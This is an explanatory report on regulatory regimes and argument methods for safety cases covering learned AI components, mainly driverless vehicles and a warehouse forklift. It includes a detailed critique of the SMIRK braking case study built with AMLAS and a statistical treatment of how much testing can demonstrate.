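California decides which companies may test and deploy driverless vehicles on its roads, though it does not approve vehicle designs. On 28 April 2026 its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted regulations that require a structured safety case covering a vehicle's hardware, software and operations. Including operations is sensible because a driverless taxi service also depends on remote staff, maintenance and instructions for firefighters when a car blocks their way.

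In California, companies must test with a safety driver and then without one before they apply for commercial deployment. Each phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy ones, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A developer of driverless cars would therefore log at least 100,000 miles before deployment, and a truck developer would log at least a million.

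Anyone can check the mileage, but the total doesn't show whether the vehicle drove those miles in fog or always on the same sunny streets. In the safety case, the company has to connect the miles to the conditions in which it wants to operate. If the department has doubts after granting a permit, it can limit the number of vehicles, their speed, or the area or weather in which they run. These limits correspond closely to the context of a safety case, so the department can narrow the claim when the evidence supports only part of it.

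### The SELF DRIVE bill

US federal law does not require a safety case for automated driving. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which must be specific and objective. That works well for brakes, and in June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal or hand control in vehicles that no human will drive, while keeping the stopping-distance requirements. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) quotes NHTSA as calling whether the brakes come on appropriately in a given situation "an independent question". The forklift's safety case also separates stopping from detection.

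The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced on 5 February 2026, would address that second question with a safety case. At the end of June it was still a bill, and Covington called the path to a comprehensive federal framework "uncertain". Under U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), nobody could sell an automated driving system, or a vehicle equipped with one, unless its manufacturer had developed a safety case. The case would have to support the conclusion that the system presents no unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. Its required contents include:

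- the system's hardware, software, sensors and backups
- its operational design domain and how it drives within it
- the engineering methods, including every hazard analysis
- an analysis of safety performance, with the manufacturer's own acceptance criteria
- an explanation of how the vehicle meets a list of competencies, such as responding to pedestrians and cyclists, obeying traffic law and recognising when it has left its domain

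Under the bill, NHTSA would have to issue a safety standard by 30 September 2027 requiring a safety case for each version of the driving system. The bill refers to "objective content requirements" in an attempt to fit safety cases into a system of objective standards. An official can check objectively that a document contains a hazard analysis, but assessing the quality of that analysis takes judgement, and the bill assigns nobody to do this before sale. NHTSA could set up a procedure for manufacturers to certify that they had *completed* a safety case, which they would hand over only on request.

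The Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, objects that manufacturers would not have to submit their safety cases routinely. Supporters could answer that American vehicle regulation already works this way, since manufacturers certify their vehicles first and NHTSA investigates later. But NHTSA can check a manufacturer's figures for stopping distance by measuring the distance itself, whereas to check a safety case it has to read the argument. A manufacturer that doesn't expect anyone to read its safety case has less reason to look hard for weaknesses in it.

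The objection matters more because the bill would also limit the states' powers. A state could no longer fully or partly prohibit the sale of a driving system if the manufacturer had developed a safety case that met the federal requirements, even if no official had read it. The bill would preserve state powers over areas such as traffic laws, registration and safety inspections, so it's unclear how much of California's permit system would survive.

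In June, NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for automated vehicles. According to Covington, the agency cited comments suggesting that few companies would have joined, as well as safety advocates' concern that a voluntary programme would not be comprehensive enough. On 31 July, NHTSA opened a year-long consultation on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the administration is also developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

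### UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

A law that requires a safety case gives little guidance on what to write in it. Two industry documents give more, but neither has legal force unless a law or contract refers to it.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, chiefly road vehicles. It requires a safety case made of claims, arguments and evidence. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* notes that this case covers the infrastructure and the company's processes as well as the vehicle. The standard doesn't prescribe a technology or a number of test miles, but it does require an independent assessment. It also contains long lists of common pitfalls and of topics that the author must address or at least consider, which can help the author catch overlooked hazards, such as people lying in the road.

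Many engineers have reviewed and revised the lists, which partly addresses Rushby's worry that a safety case for a single product has too few critical readers. An assessor can establish that the case deals with every listed topic, but the manufacturer still chooses how much risk to accept and has to defend that choice.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, focuses on the AI inside a road vehicle. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard.) Older standards deal with electronic faults and with functions that are inadequate even when nothing is broken, and ISO/PAS 8800 extends both to learned components. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the developer derives safety requirements for the AI system from those of the vehicle, manages the training and test data as carefully as other safety-related work, and monitors the system in operation.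 The developer then has to write an assurance argument explaining why the AI system meets its safety requirements.

An argument that follows ISO/PAS 8800 could support one branch of a UL 4600 safety case, such as the claim that the perception system detects cyclists. The forklift's maker could use parts of both documents, but would have to replace the road hazards with warehouse hazards.

### England's health service

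The National Health Service in England has separate clinical safety standards for companies that make digital products (DCB0129) and for the hospitals, surgeries and other organisations that deploy them (DCB0160). NHS England treats both as mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. They apply to health software generally and contain little that is specific to machine learning.

The manufacturer and the customer each keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case report arguing that the remaining risk to patients is acceptable. Each must also appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management, to oversee the work. The manufacturer gives its report to the customer, whose safety officer uses it to prepare the local case.

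AI note-taking tools show why two cases are useful. The tools listen to a consultation and draft the clinical record, and they may leave out an allergy or add a symptom the patient never mentioned. In April 2025, NHS England issued guidance telling organisations to obtain the supplier's DCB0129 documents and complete their own DCB0160 assessment before using these tools. The supplier can provide evidence on how often the drafts contain errors, but only the surgery can show that its doctors have time to read each draft before signing it.

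The scheme's main weakness is in how the reports are reviewed. Neither report needs a regulator's approval, so the scheme depends on local safety officers having enough time and expertise to challenge a supplier, and many NHS organisations do not comply fully. Some note-taking tools also count as medical devices, and a safety case does not exempt their manufacturers from meeting device law separately.

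### Railways

Railways take a more formal approach. EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related electronic signalling systems, requires a safety case with a fixed structure. The supplier defines the system, reports on how it managed quality and safety, sets out the technical evidence, lists the other safety cases this one depends on, and draws a conclusion. An independent assessor examines the safety case, and the railway or the safety authority relies on the assessment to decide whether the system may enter service.

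EN 50129 also lets suppliers build safety cases in layers. A supplier can make one case for a product, such as a device that detects trains, another for a typical use of it, and a third for its installation on a particular line. Each new installation can reuse the earlier cases if its engineers show that the conditions attached to the product hold on their line. This approach would suit a maker of camera systems for several kinds of forklift.

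The standard assumes that engineers specified the system's behaviour, which is a problem for trains that rely on learned perception. Driverless metros mostly avoid this problem by keeping people off the tracks with barriers and platform doors. A regional line has level crossings, open platforms and trespassers, so a driverless train there would need to detect obstacles as a human driver does. The German research project safe.trAIn, which Siemens led from 2022 to 2024, worked on how to argue that a learned system can do this safely. Its partners combined railway safety standards with methods for specifying the operational design domain, testing the network and structuring the evidence. The project did not put a driverless regional train into service, so it is stronger evidence that engineers can draft such a safety case than that an authority would accept one.

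### Aviation's list of objectives

Aviation has some of the strictest approval procedures of any industry. The regulator accepts a set of objectives for software, such as those in DO-178C, and the applicant shows that it has met each of them. The applicant doesn't generally have to argue from first principles that its software is safe. The DO-178C objectives suit hand-written code better than a trained network.

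The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with new objectives for learned components. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, introduces "learning assurance", a set of development steps that cover the data, the training and the trained model. An applicant has to define the operational design domain, show that the data represent it adequately, and provide evidence that the model performs well on new inputs. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them, but excludes those that keep learning in flight. In November 2025, EASA published a first regulatory proposal on the trustworthiness of AI, which began turning this work into formal guidance. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been preparing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and certifying aeronautical products that contain machine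 learning.

Objectives are more predictable for applicants than an open-ended argument, and different assessors are more likely to reach the same verdict. But someone has to know in advance which objectives are enough, and aviation has little experience with learned components. EASA's objectives also require applicants to explain a good deal, such as why a data set is representative. They therefore differ from a safety case more at the top of the argument, where the regulator decides what the applicant has to show, than in the detailed justification below it.

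### What machinery lacks by comparison

The regimes differ most in who has to read the safety case and what happens without one.

| Regime | Who writes the case | Who reads it | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 (expected January 2027) | Vehicle manufacturer | National approval authority | Needed for type approval |
| California | Vehicle manufacturer | Department of Motor Vehicles | Part of the permit requirements |
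| SELF DRIVE bill (not law in June 2026) | Manufacturer | NHTSA, if it asks | Needed for sale, without prior approval |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Supplier and NHS organisation, separately | Their clinical safety officers | Required for use in the NHS in England |
| EN 50129 | Supplier | Independent assessor, then railway or authority | Supports acceptance into service |
| EU machinery law | Nobody is obliged to | A notified body in some cases | None of its own |

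All the regimes that require a safety case make a named organisation responsible for the argument and tie it to a stated use, and none relies on a single test score. Most also examine the organisation behind the product, through audits, safety officers or reports on how the supplier managed safety.

The forklift's maker need not write such an argument, and if it builds the frozen camera system itself, it probably needs no outside assessor. The maker of a driverless delivery van seeking approval under Regulation 185 will need both the argument and an outside assessor. The van is faster and drives among the general public, which justifies stricter treatment. But both vehicles depend on a learned component to avoid hitting people, and a sound argument for that component is no easier to make for a warehouse forklift than for a van.

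Machinery law also has no counterpart to the second NHS safety case. The truck's maker can state what lighting and floor its camera system needs, but the company running the warehouse controls the lamps, the shift patterns and the stacks of pallets that hide people from view. Employers have their own duties under workplace safety law, but they are not required to show in writing that the assumptions in the maker's argument hold in their building.

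## How is the case for a learned component built?

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, is a popular way to build the argument for a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, model learning, model verification and deployment. At each stage the maker gathers evidence and fills in a ready-made piece of argument, and the six pieces together form the component's safety case. The method mainly suits models that learn from labelled examples before use and then stay fixed, like the forklift's frozen network.

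Few complete safety cases for learned components have been published. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published one in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* for SMIRK, an emergency braking system for cars that they built for this purpose. They believe it is the first complete use of AMLAS by people who did not invent the method, although the inventors gave them a workshop.

SMIRK does much the same job as the forklift's camera system. A radar detects an object ahead. If a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network uses the camera image to determine whether the object is a pedestrian. A second network then checks whether the image resembles the training data, and simple rules reject implausible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the first network identifies a pedestrian and the result passes both checks, the car brakes. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers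 warn against using it in a real vehicle.

### Scoping and safety requirements

The scoping stage sets the top claim, which is that the component, in its stated environment, meets the safety requirements the system's engineers have assigned to it. For the forklift, the claim is that the camera system detects people ahead of the truck in time. The supporting documents describe the whole system, its surroundings and the component's role. They should also account for other safeguards. A laser scanner covering the same path could reduce the performance required of the camera. A design that relies on a human supervisor has to allow for people's tendency to trust machines too much.

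Borg and colleagues chose a very easy operational design domain so that they could finish a complete case. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings, in clear daylight and with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. In a hazard workshop, the team found that the component could cause harm in two ways, by missing a pedestrian or by making the car brake when no pedestrian was in danger, which they call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but one that the driver can still prevent by braking, whereas the driver has no chance to counteract ghost braking.

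AMLAS does not cover whether the engineers assigned the right requirements to the learned component. The safety case for the whole system has to justify those requirements, and the forklift's maker also has to address the truck's swinging rear there.

In the second stage, the maker translates the assigned requirements into measurable properties of the model and has to show, usually through expert review or simulation, that the translation preserves the original intent. Hawkins and colleagues call the difficulty a "semantic gap", because people know what they mean by "detect a pedestrian" but find it very hard to write down completely. They want requirements for both performance (measured scores such as accuracy) and robustness (whether those scores hold up when the light changes or a sensor degrades).

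The main performance requirements for SMIRK's pedestrian detector are:

- It identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%.
- It misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It produces false alarms in no more than 0.1% of images within 80 metres.
- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it misses a pedestrian in no more than one image.
- It locates pedestrians to within 50 centimetres.

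The robustness requirements add that the component must detect people of any size and appearance, in any upright pose. They don't cover people sitting or lying on the road. Reviewers from the partner organisations inspected the requirements, first individually and then together, and added those on size and appearance as a result.

The reviewers could not determine whether the numbers were safe. The 93% comes from the AMLAS guidance, which gives it only as an example of what a requirement might look like. Testing by Borg and colleagues showed only that SMIRK could reach it. The case does not link a 7% miss rate to a number of injured pedestrians. The forklift's maker could not reuse these figures, because its forklift has no driver to brake when the camera fails. It also could not assume that several images of the same person make a miss very unlikely, because a network that misses someone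 in one image will often miss them in the next.

### Data

At the third stage, the team claims that the data are sufficient for developing and checking the model. AMLAS divides sufficiency into four properties. Relevant data resemble what the component will encounter, such as images from a camera mounted at the forklift's height. Complete data cover the range of conditions, accurate data have correct labels, and balanced data include enough examples of each important group. The evidence is a justification for the data requirements, a log of how the team collected the data, and checks that the data meet the requirements.

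Completeness is especially hard to show. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises 43 road signs. Combining those signs with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction already gives 16,856 cases. A real data set will usually lack some of them, and the maker has to explain why the gaps don't matter.

AMLAS also requires three separate data sets. Developers train and tune the model on the first and test it themselves on the second. The third, the verification data, should contain difficult but realistic cases, and the developers must not see it.

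Borg and colleagues generated all their images in the simulator. They sent eight human figures along 616 different routes each, which makes 4,928 scenarios, and added 100 scenarios with moving cubes, cones and other basic shapes. The data take up about 185 gigabytes. The team then divided the figures among the three sets:

| Data set | People | Shapes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Two men and a woman in casual or business clothes | Cylinder | Not stated in total |
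| Internal test | A man and a woman in casual or business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone | 139,526 |
| Verification | A businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker | Cube, pyramid | 208,884 |

This is a better test than putting different images of the same people in each set, because the detector had been given no images of children or construction workers before verification. But the road, the light and the camera hardly varied, so the images were much more alike than a reader would expect from their number.

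The data stage leaves open whether the images resemble the real world. AMLAS allows simulated data but requires the maker to show that the differences from reality don't matter. Borg and colleagues largely avoid this question because SMIRK's stated environment is a simulator. They acknowledge that their data contain very little variety among non-pedestrian objects, because nothing appears in the simulator unless someone adds it. In a warehouse, the network would have to distinguish people from coats on hooks, life-size posters and reflections in plastic wrapping.

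### Training the model

At the fourth stage, the maker claims that it developed the model appropriately. It supports this claim with its own test results and a log of its decisions, including why it chose the model type and settings. The log should also explain why the maker chose the final model, since several candidates may meet all the requirements but make different mistakes.

Borg and colleagues trained YOLOv5s, an off-the-shelf object detector with about 7.5 million adjustable parameters, on their own images. The detector gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score, and SMIRK treats the object as a person if the score is above a set threshold. A lower threshold detects more people but causes more ghost braking. The team chose 0.448, which kept false alarms on the development data within the 0.1% limit.

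On the internal test data, however, the false alarm rate within 80 metres was 0.42%, and cones were the most common cause. The team therefore relied on the second network, an autoencoder, to meet the requirement. An autoencoder compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It is less accurate on images unlike those it trained on, so a large reconstruction error suggests the detector's output may be unreliable. With this check, the false alarm rate fell to 0.012%.

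These results do not show how the model will perform on data from elsewhere. The threshold also depends on a judgement about how many ghost brakings to accept to avoid missing one pedestrian, and the training log can record that judgement without showing that it is right. Borg and colleagues warn that the formula for selecting the "best" model involves the same kind of trade-off, so the whole team needs to agree on it.

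### Verification

Next, people who did not build the model have to show that it meets each safety requirement on the data withheld from the developers. AMLAS accepts tests, mathematical proof or both. For SMIRK, Semcon led the development of the model, and engineers from another company, Infotiv, tested it. They used only tests because the team considered proof methods too immature for such a complex network.

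The table gives the main results for the verification data, first for the detector alone and then with the check for unfamiliar inputs.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
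| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% in the requirements, 3% in the test report | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement, but this is doubtful for the last one. As written, that requirement allows repeated misses in only 1% of sequences, but they judged the results against a limit of 3%. With the check switched on, SMIRK meets only the 3% limit.

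The check also reduced false alarms, but it increased the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. According to the published breakdown, 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses involved adult men, and the only adult man in the verification data was the construction worker. The simulator sent every figure along the same routes, and the child appeared in 30,731 images within 50 metres. If the worker appeared about as often, SMIRK missed him in about 8% of the images he appeared in, which is above the 7% limit. SMIRK probably missed him so often because nobody in the training images was dressed like him.

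Borg and colleagues analysed one group separately: children, whom they considered the most difficult. SMIRK missed them in only 0.81% of images within 50 metres. But an assessor of the forklift would care much more about the construction worker, since many people in a warehouse wear similar clothes. The overall miss rate of 3.2% hides the problem with the construction worker because it also includes people whom SMIRK almost never missed.

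SMIRK also had difficulty with pedestrians at the edge of the image, missing 16% with the detector alone and 22% with the check. Only 1,031 images, less than 1% of the verification data, showed such pedestrians, so these misses barely affect the overall score. Such cases could be far more common in a warehouse, where people step out from behind racks.

AMLAS requires the maker to show that the test platform represents the real one, but the guidance does not develop this part of the argument. This could be the hardest part for a maker that tests in simulation. Borg and colleagues found in earlier work that very similar tests in two simulators can produce considerably different results.

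### Deployment

The last stage moves from the model to the complete system. The maker claims that the component still meets its requirements once installed and will continue to do so in use. The evidence includes tests of the whole system in realistic scenarios, a log of the errors the maker expects, and a design that detects those errors and responds safely.

For SMIRK, the chosen ranges of distance, speed, direction and appearance gave 2,430 possible scenarios with a pedestrian. The team selected 25 so that every pair of values occurred together at least once, and selected 13 of 324 scenarios with shapes in the same way. SMIRK never braked for a shape. It braked for the pedestrian in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had barely slowed when it hit her.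 The collisions did not count as failures because the requirement was only to begin braking.

SMIRK braked for the construction worker in all four scenarios that included him. A few successful system tests cannot replace the image results, because a fault that affects one worker in twelve could easily go undetected in four trials.

The two vehicles also need opposite responses to unfamiliar input. If SMIRK's check rejects an image, the car doesn't brake and the human driver remains in control. The driverless forklift has nobody to take over, so it would have to stop. A rejected image would then risk an unnecessary stop rather than a missed person, so the forklift's maker could not reuse this part of SMIRK's argument. The check also could not reliably tell shapes from people at close range, so the team turned it off for objects less than 10 metres away. Many of the forklift's encounters with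 people would be closer than that.

AMLAS leaves much of the evidence about continued safe operation to other guidance, and SMIRK has never operated on a road. Among other limitations of the simulator, the SMIRK team gave all pedestrians the same radar signature and used a simplified one for all shapes. The team acknowledges that more realistic signatures might have changed the system test results. The industrial partners feared liability and were reluctant to put their names to the work, so the team removed most of the information about who had contributed what. This makes the case harder to scrutinise.

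AMLAS prescribes 34 documents and other items of evidence. The safety case for SMIRK needed all of them, even though its operational design domain was limited to a sunny road with one pedestrian. A real forklift would have a much larger operational design domain.

### Does the tree really divide the problem?

A safety case is easier to build and check if people can settle its claims separately. One team can show that the forklift stops within two metres while another shows that the camera detects people at four metres, and neither needs the other's results. Wolny and colleagues object that AMLAS breaks a claim about sufficient safety down into claims about sufficiently good data and a sufficiently correct model, which depend on each other and so cannot be settled separately. The number of images of crouching workers needed depends on which network will learn from them, and the best network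 may depend on which images are available.

The three figures in SMIRK's development data were enough for the detector, which missed the construction worker in only 54 of about 69,000 images, but not for the autoencoder, whose check raised the number of misses to 2,600. A reviewer looking only at the data could not have known whether three figures were enough.

Wolny and colleagues credit this objection to Michael Kläs's group at Fraunhofer, which again includes Rasmus Adler, so the two groups are not independent critics. In 2021, Kläs's group made two broader complaints about existing argument patterns, including AMLAS. The first was that it is hard to show that a list of sub-claims is complete, especially if it consists of known weaknesses of neural networks. The second was that it is hard to connect a low-level measurement to safety. For example, engineers can measure what share of a network's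 neurons their tests activated, but no one knows what share would be enough for a particular use. The group suspected that both problems arise because the patterns don't make clear how much risk is acceptable.

The AMLAS guidance predates this criticism but partly answers it. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that the stages depend on one another, and tell makers to return to earlier stages if later ones reveal a problem. In their diagrams, the verification results directly support the claim that the model meets its safety requirements. The claims about data and training are attached to the side of that claim as reasons for confidence, rather than placed under it as ordinary sub-claims. If a model passes a sound independent test, the maker doesn't also need to prove that the amount of training data was enough.

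This answers the objection for training data better than for verification data. The test is sound only if the verification images are good enough, and AMLAS again requires "sufficient" data without giving a measure. Hawkins and colleagues require an explicit statement of acceptable risk, but it comes from the system's engineers and isn't part of the component's argument. A convenient number can easily replace that statement, as SMIRK shows.

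### Arguing from two standards of acceptable risk

Kläs's group proposed putting acceptable risk at the top of the argument. Two claims directly support the claim that the component is sufficiently safe. The first is that the component fails no more often than a stated limit. The second is that the maker has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable, the standard that British law already applied to offshore platforms.

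Each claim covers a weakness in the other. The group gives the example of a traffic sign recogniser that misreads one stop sign in 200. Even if no maker could reasonably do better, a car that relied on it would regularly drive through junctions without giving way, so the maker's best effort is not enough. But a fixed limit alone gives the maker no reason to improve a component that already meets it, even when a cheap improvement becomes available.

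The group illustrates this with an automated guided vehicle, a driverless truck that carries materials. Forklift drivers adjust their speed according to whether pedestrians have made eye contact or waved them on. A driverless truck could do something similar if an AI component detected that a person had seen it and was giving way. The dangerous error is detecting a signal that nobody gave, because the truck might then drive on towards the person.

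For the first claim, the maker sets a limit of one such error in *N* cases. The group suggests deriving *N* from a "positive risk balance", meaning the truck should be safer than one with a human driver. It also considered comparing the truck's risk with people's ordinary risk of death, but this would require failure rates that AI may be unable to achieve. A third option, comparing the truck with an existing technical system, is often impossible because no older system does the same job.

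The argument then follows the component through five phases, and each phase supports one or both claims:

| Phase | Error limit | As low as reasonably practicable |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Defines the limit and the conditions of use | Guides the later work |
| Construction | No contribution | Shows that the maker took reasonable measures |
| Analysis | No contribution | Shows where further work would still help |
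| Testing | Provides the statistical evidence | No contribution |
| Operation | Detects use outside the tested conditions | Collects data for improvements and catches uncertain outputs |

During construction and analysis, the maker keeps improving the data and the model until further effort would bring too little benefit to justify it, and records when it reached that point. It doesn't have to show that the training data are "sufficient" in an absolute sense. A separate test then has to show, with a stated level of confidence, that the error rate is below the limit. In the group's example, the chance that the test passes a component whose error rate exceeds the limit must be less than one in 10,000. The number of test cases this requires is a separate and often severe problem.

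This structure would have exposed the weakness in SMIRK's 93% target by requiring SMIRK to derive the figure from an acceptable number of injuries. It also separates development from testing more cleanly than AMLAS does. A maker can improve its training data without changing the test, and the testers don't need to know why the model works.

However, the group does not calculate *N*, the hardest number to set, for its truck, because the limit depends on the function and its use. It also concedes that critics could attack both claims. Engineers don't yet know which measures work best for AI, so it is difficult to say what is reasonably practicable, and there is little experience to support the numerical targets. The group proposes to collect data during operation and strengthen the argument over time, but this doesn't help an assessor who has to decide before the first truck is sold.

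A follow-up, *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), breaks the claim about the error limit down further. A test result alone can make a component look safer than it is if the argument ignores the quality of the test data or the chance that someone uses the component outside its intended conditions. Suppose the forklift misses one person in 10,000 in good light, but 1% of its encounters take place in light too poor for the camera. If it misses everyone in poor light, the overall miss rate is:

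0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0101

That is about one person in 100. The maker could test the truck in good light for years without improving this figure, and would gain far more by making sure the truck stops when the light fails.

### From the component to the whole machine

Both methods produce an argument about the camera system, which the forklift's maker still has to connect to the argument about the truck. If a supplier makes the camera system, Adler and Kläs suggest in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) that the supplier write its own case. In the top claim, the supplier guarantees certain properties of the component under stated conditions. The truck's maker then checks that the guarantees cover what the truck needs and that the truck meets the conditions. For example, the supplier might guarantee detection at four metres if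 the camera is one metre above the floor. If the maker mounts it two metres above the floor, the guarantee no longer supports the truck's case.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) begins with the whole system and the people around it, because matching parts do not ensure that the whole machine is safe. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case covers safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects the social, ethical and technical parts of the argument so that readers can trace how they affect one another. A grounded case follows established safety practice, including attention to context and effort in proportion to the risk.

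AMLAS is still part of this larger argument. In the University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy announces world-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*, John McDermid, the centre's director and a co-author, describes BIG as consolidating AMLAS with SACE, York's method for autonomous systems in complex environments. SACE covers the system's behaviour inside and outside its intended conditions and its interactions with people. The forklift's maker could use it to justify the requirements that AMLAS assumes.

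The "balanced" part would also cover issues that a detection score does not measure. The maker could reduce the miss rate by filming workers all day and training on the images, but the workers might reasonably object. A camera system could also meet its overall target while missing wheelchair users much more often than other people. In a BIG argument, the maker would have to state these trade-offs and explain why they are acceptable.

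A wider argument also gives the maker more to write and the assessor more to judge. BIG does not set the permitted miss rate or show that a simulator is realistic. Adding a long discussion of privacy will not strengthen a maker's weak argument for its camera. BIG is most useful for finding missing claims, which the AMLAS evidence or the two risk standards then have to support.

### When there is no separate component

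To use AMLAS, engineers must be able to identify a learned component and assign safety requirements to it. The University of York's *The BIG Argument* also covers general-purpose AI models, where the component may have no clear boundary. For example, some experimental driving systems use a vision-language-action model, a single model that turns camera images and instructions in ordinary language into driving actions. Like other end-to-end systems, these may have no separate pedestrian detector to assess.

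Such a system can also cause harm by obeying its passenger, for example if the passenger tells the car to reverse while a child is standing behind it. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) developed two argument patterns for this problem, which are reusable arguments with blanks for the details of a particular system. One is used to argue that the system rejects dangerous instructions, and the other that it accepts safe ones.

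Yu and colleagues divide the argument by situation instead of by component. They applied this method to SimLingo, a vision-language-action system that drives in the CARLA simulator. They list nine manoeuvres or situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking, reversing and waiting at an intersection, and for each they consider which instructions would be dangerous and what would happen if the car obeyed. They also extend ordinary hazard analysis with "safe events", which describe the expected result of following a harmless instruction. Each combination leads to a smaller claim, and the engineers keep breaking claims down until they can support every one with evidence from the system.

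This gives an assessor specific behaviour to test even when the model's workings are obscure. The forklift's maker could use the same approach if it let workers give the truck spoken orders. One claim would be that the truck will not reverse while somebody is behind it, whatever the worker says.

The division depends on how complete the list of situations is, and the nine entries describe what the car is doing but leave out most of what happens around it, such as a cyclist falling into the lane or heavy rain. Unlike claims about brakes and cameras, the claims about these situations aren't independent, because the same model produces the behaviour in all of them. The case for accepting instructions also partly reflects the simulator's scoring. Yu and colleagues explain that SimLingo should accept safe instructions so that it can reach its destination without collecting too many penalty points.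 This is a reasonable goal in a driving benchmark, but a real safety case would have to explain how refusing a safe instruction could hurt someone.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* offers templates that are not tied to a particular kind of vehicle or model. It distinguishes three types of claim. An assertion-based claim is a direct statement that the system is safe. A constrained claim holds only under stated conditions, such as the forklift staying below a certain speed in marked aisles. A capability-based claim is that the system is safe because of what it can or cannot do.

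The framework also sorts the arguments that can support these claims by type. A maker might show that several layers of protection together meet the safety criteria, compare the system with an accepted alternative, calculate the risk, explain the causes of the system's behaviour, or show that it follows recognised standards. Naming the type makes the likely gaps easier to find. If the forklift's maker compares it with human drivers, the assessor can ask for the drivers' accident rate in similar warehouses. If the maker relies on standards, the assessor can ask whether those standards cover learned components.

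The choice of template still matters. Some capability-based arguments for general-purpose AI claim that a model is too limited to do serious damage, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cautions that safety cases for the most advanced models have departed from established safety practice. An argument from limited ability would be of little use for the forklift, because a truck weighing several tonnes can kill someone however simple its software is, and a lack of ability in the camera system is the hazard. A constrained claim fits the truck much better, provided its maker can show that the constraints hold in the warehouse.

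## How much safety can testing and operating experience demonstrate?

The forklift's maker can support a claim that the camera system misses people less often than a stated limit by running its trucks and counting the misses. With a fleet of 100 trucks, it could show within a month that misses happen less than once in 10,000 hours. To show that they happen less than once in a million hours, it would need to run the same fleet for seven and a half years, and a single miss would extend that to almost twelve.

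### How long must the trucks run?

A dangerous miss here means that the camera system fails to detect a person in time for the truck to stop. Suppose that such misses occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is then e^(−λ*T*). The maker wants to show that λ is below a limit *r*, so it runs the trucks long enough that a truck exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of getting through without a miss:

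e^(−*rT*) = 0.05, so *T* = ln(20)/*r* ≈ 3/*r*

After 3/*r* hours without a miss, the maker can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below *r* per hour. This means that a truck with a rate of *r* or higher would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that this particular truck is safe enough need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the maker knew before the test.

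The table assumes that each truck runs 4,000 hours a year. Its last two rows are the limits of PL d.

| Limit on dangerous misses | Hours needed without a miss | Time for 100 trucks |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 3 days |
| One in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 4 weeks |
| One in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 9 months |
| One in 1 million hours | 3 million | 7.5 years |
| One in 10 million hours | 30 million | 75 years |

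If the truck misses once, the maker needs a longer test to keep 95% confidence in the limit. The chance of seeing *at most one* miss must now be 5%, which gives e^(−*rT*)(1 + *rT*) = 0.05 and *rT* ≈ 4.74. For a limit of one miss in a million hours, the test must run 4.74 million hours. If the maker stops at 3 million hours, its confidence drops to 80%. The maker also has to decide before the test how many misses to allow, because extending the test after every miss would give a truck that exceeds the limit repeated chances to pass.

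Trucks that are safer than the limit often fail this test too. A truck with half the permitted miss rate has a 78% chance of at least one miss in 3 million hours, and a truck with a tenth of the permitted rate has about a one in four chance.

The forklift meets only about one person an hour, so the maker could save time by staging encounters. At one a minute, 3 million encounters would take 50,000 hours, or about seven months on ten test tracks running day and night. But people in a staged test know that a truck is coming, and the maker chooses where they walk. A more typical programme of 2,000 staged crossings without a miss would support only the claim that the forklift misses no more than about one person in 670 encounters.

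### What does an hourly rate mean for a trained network?

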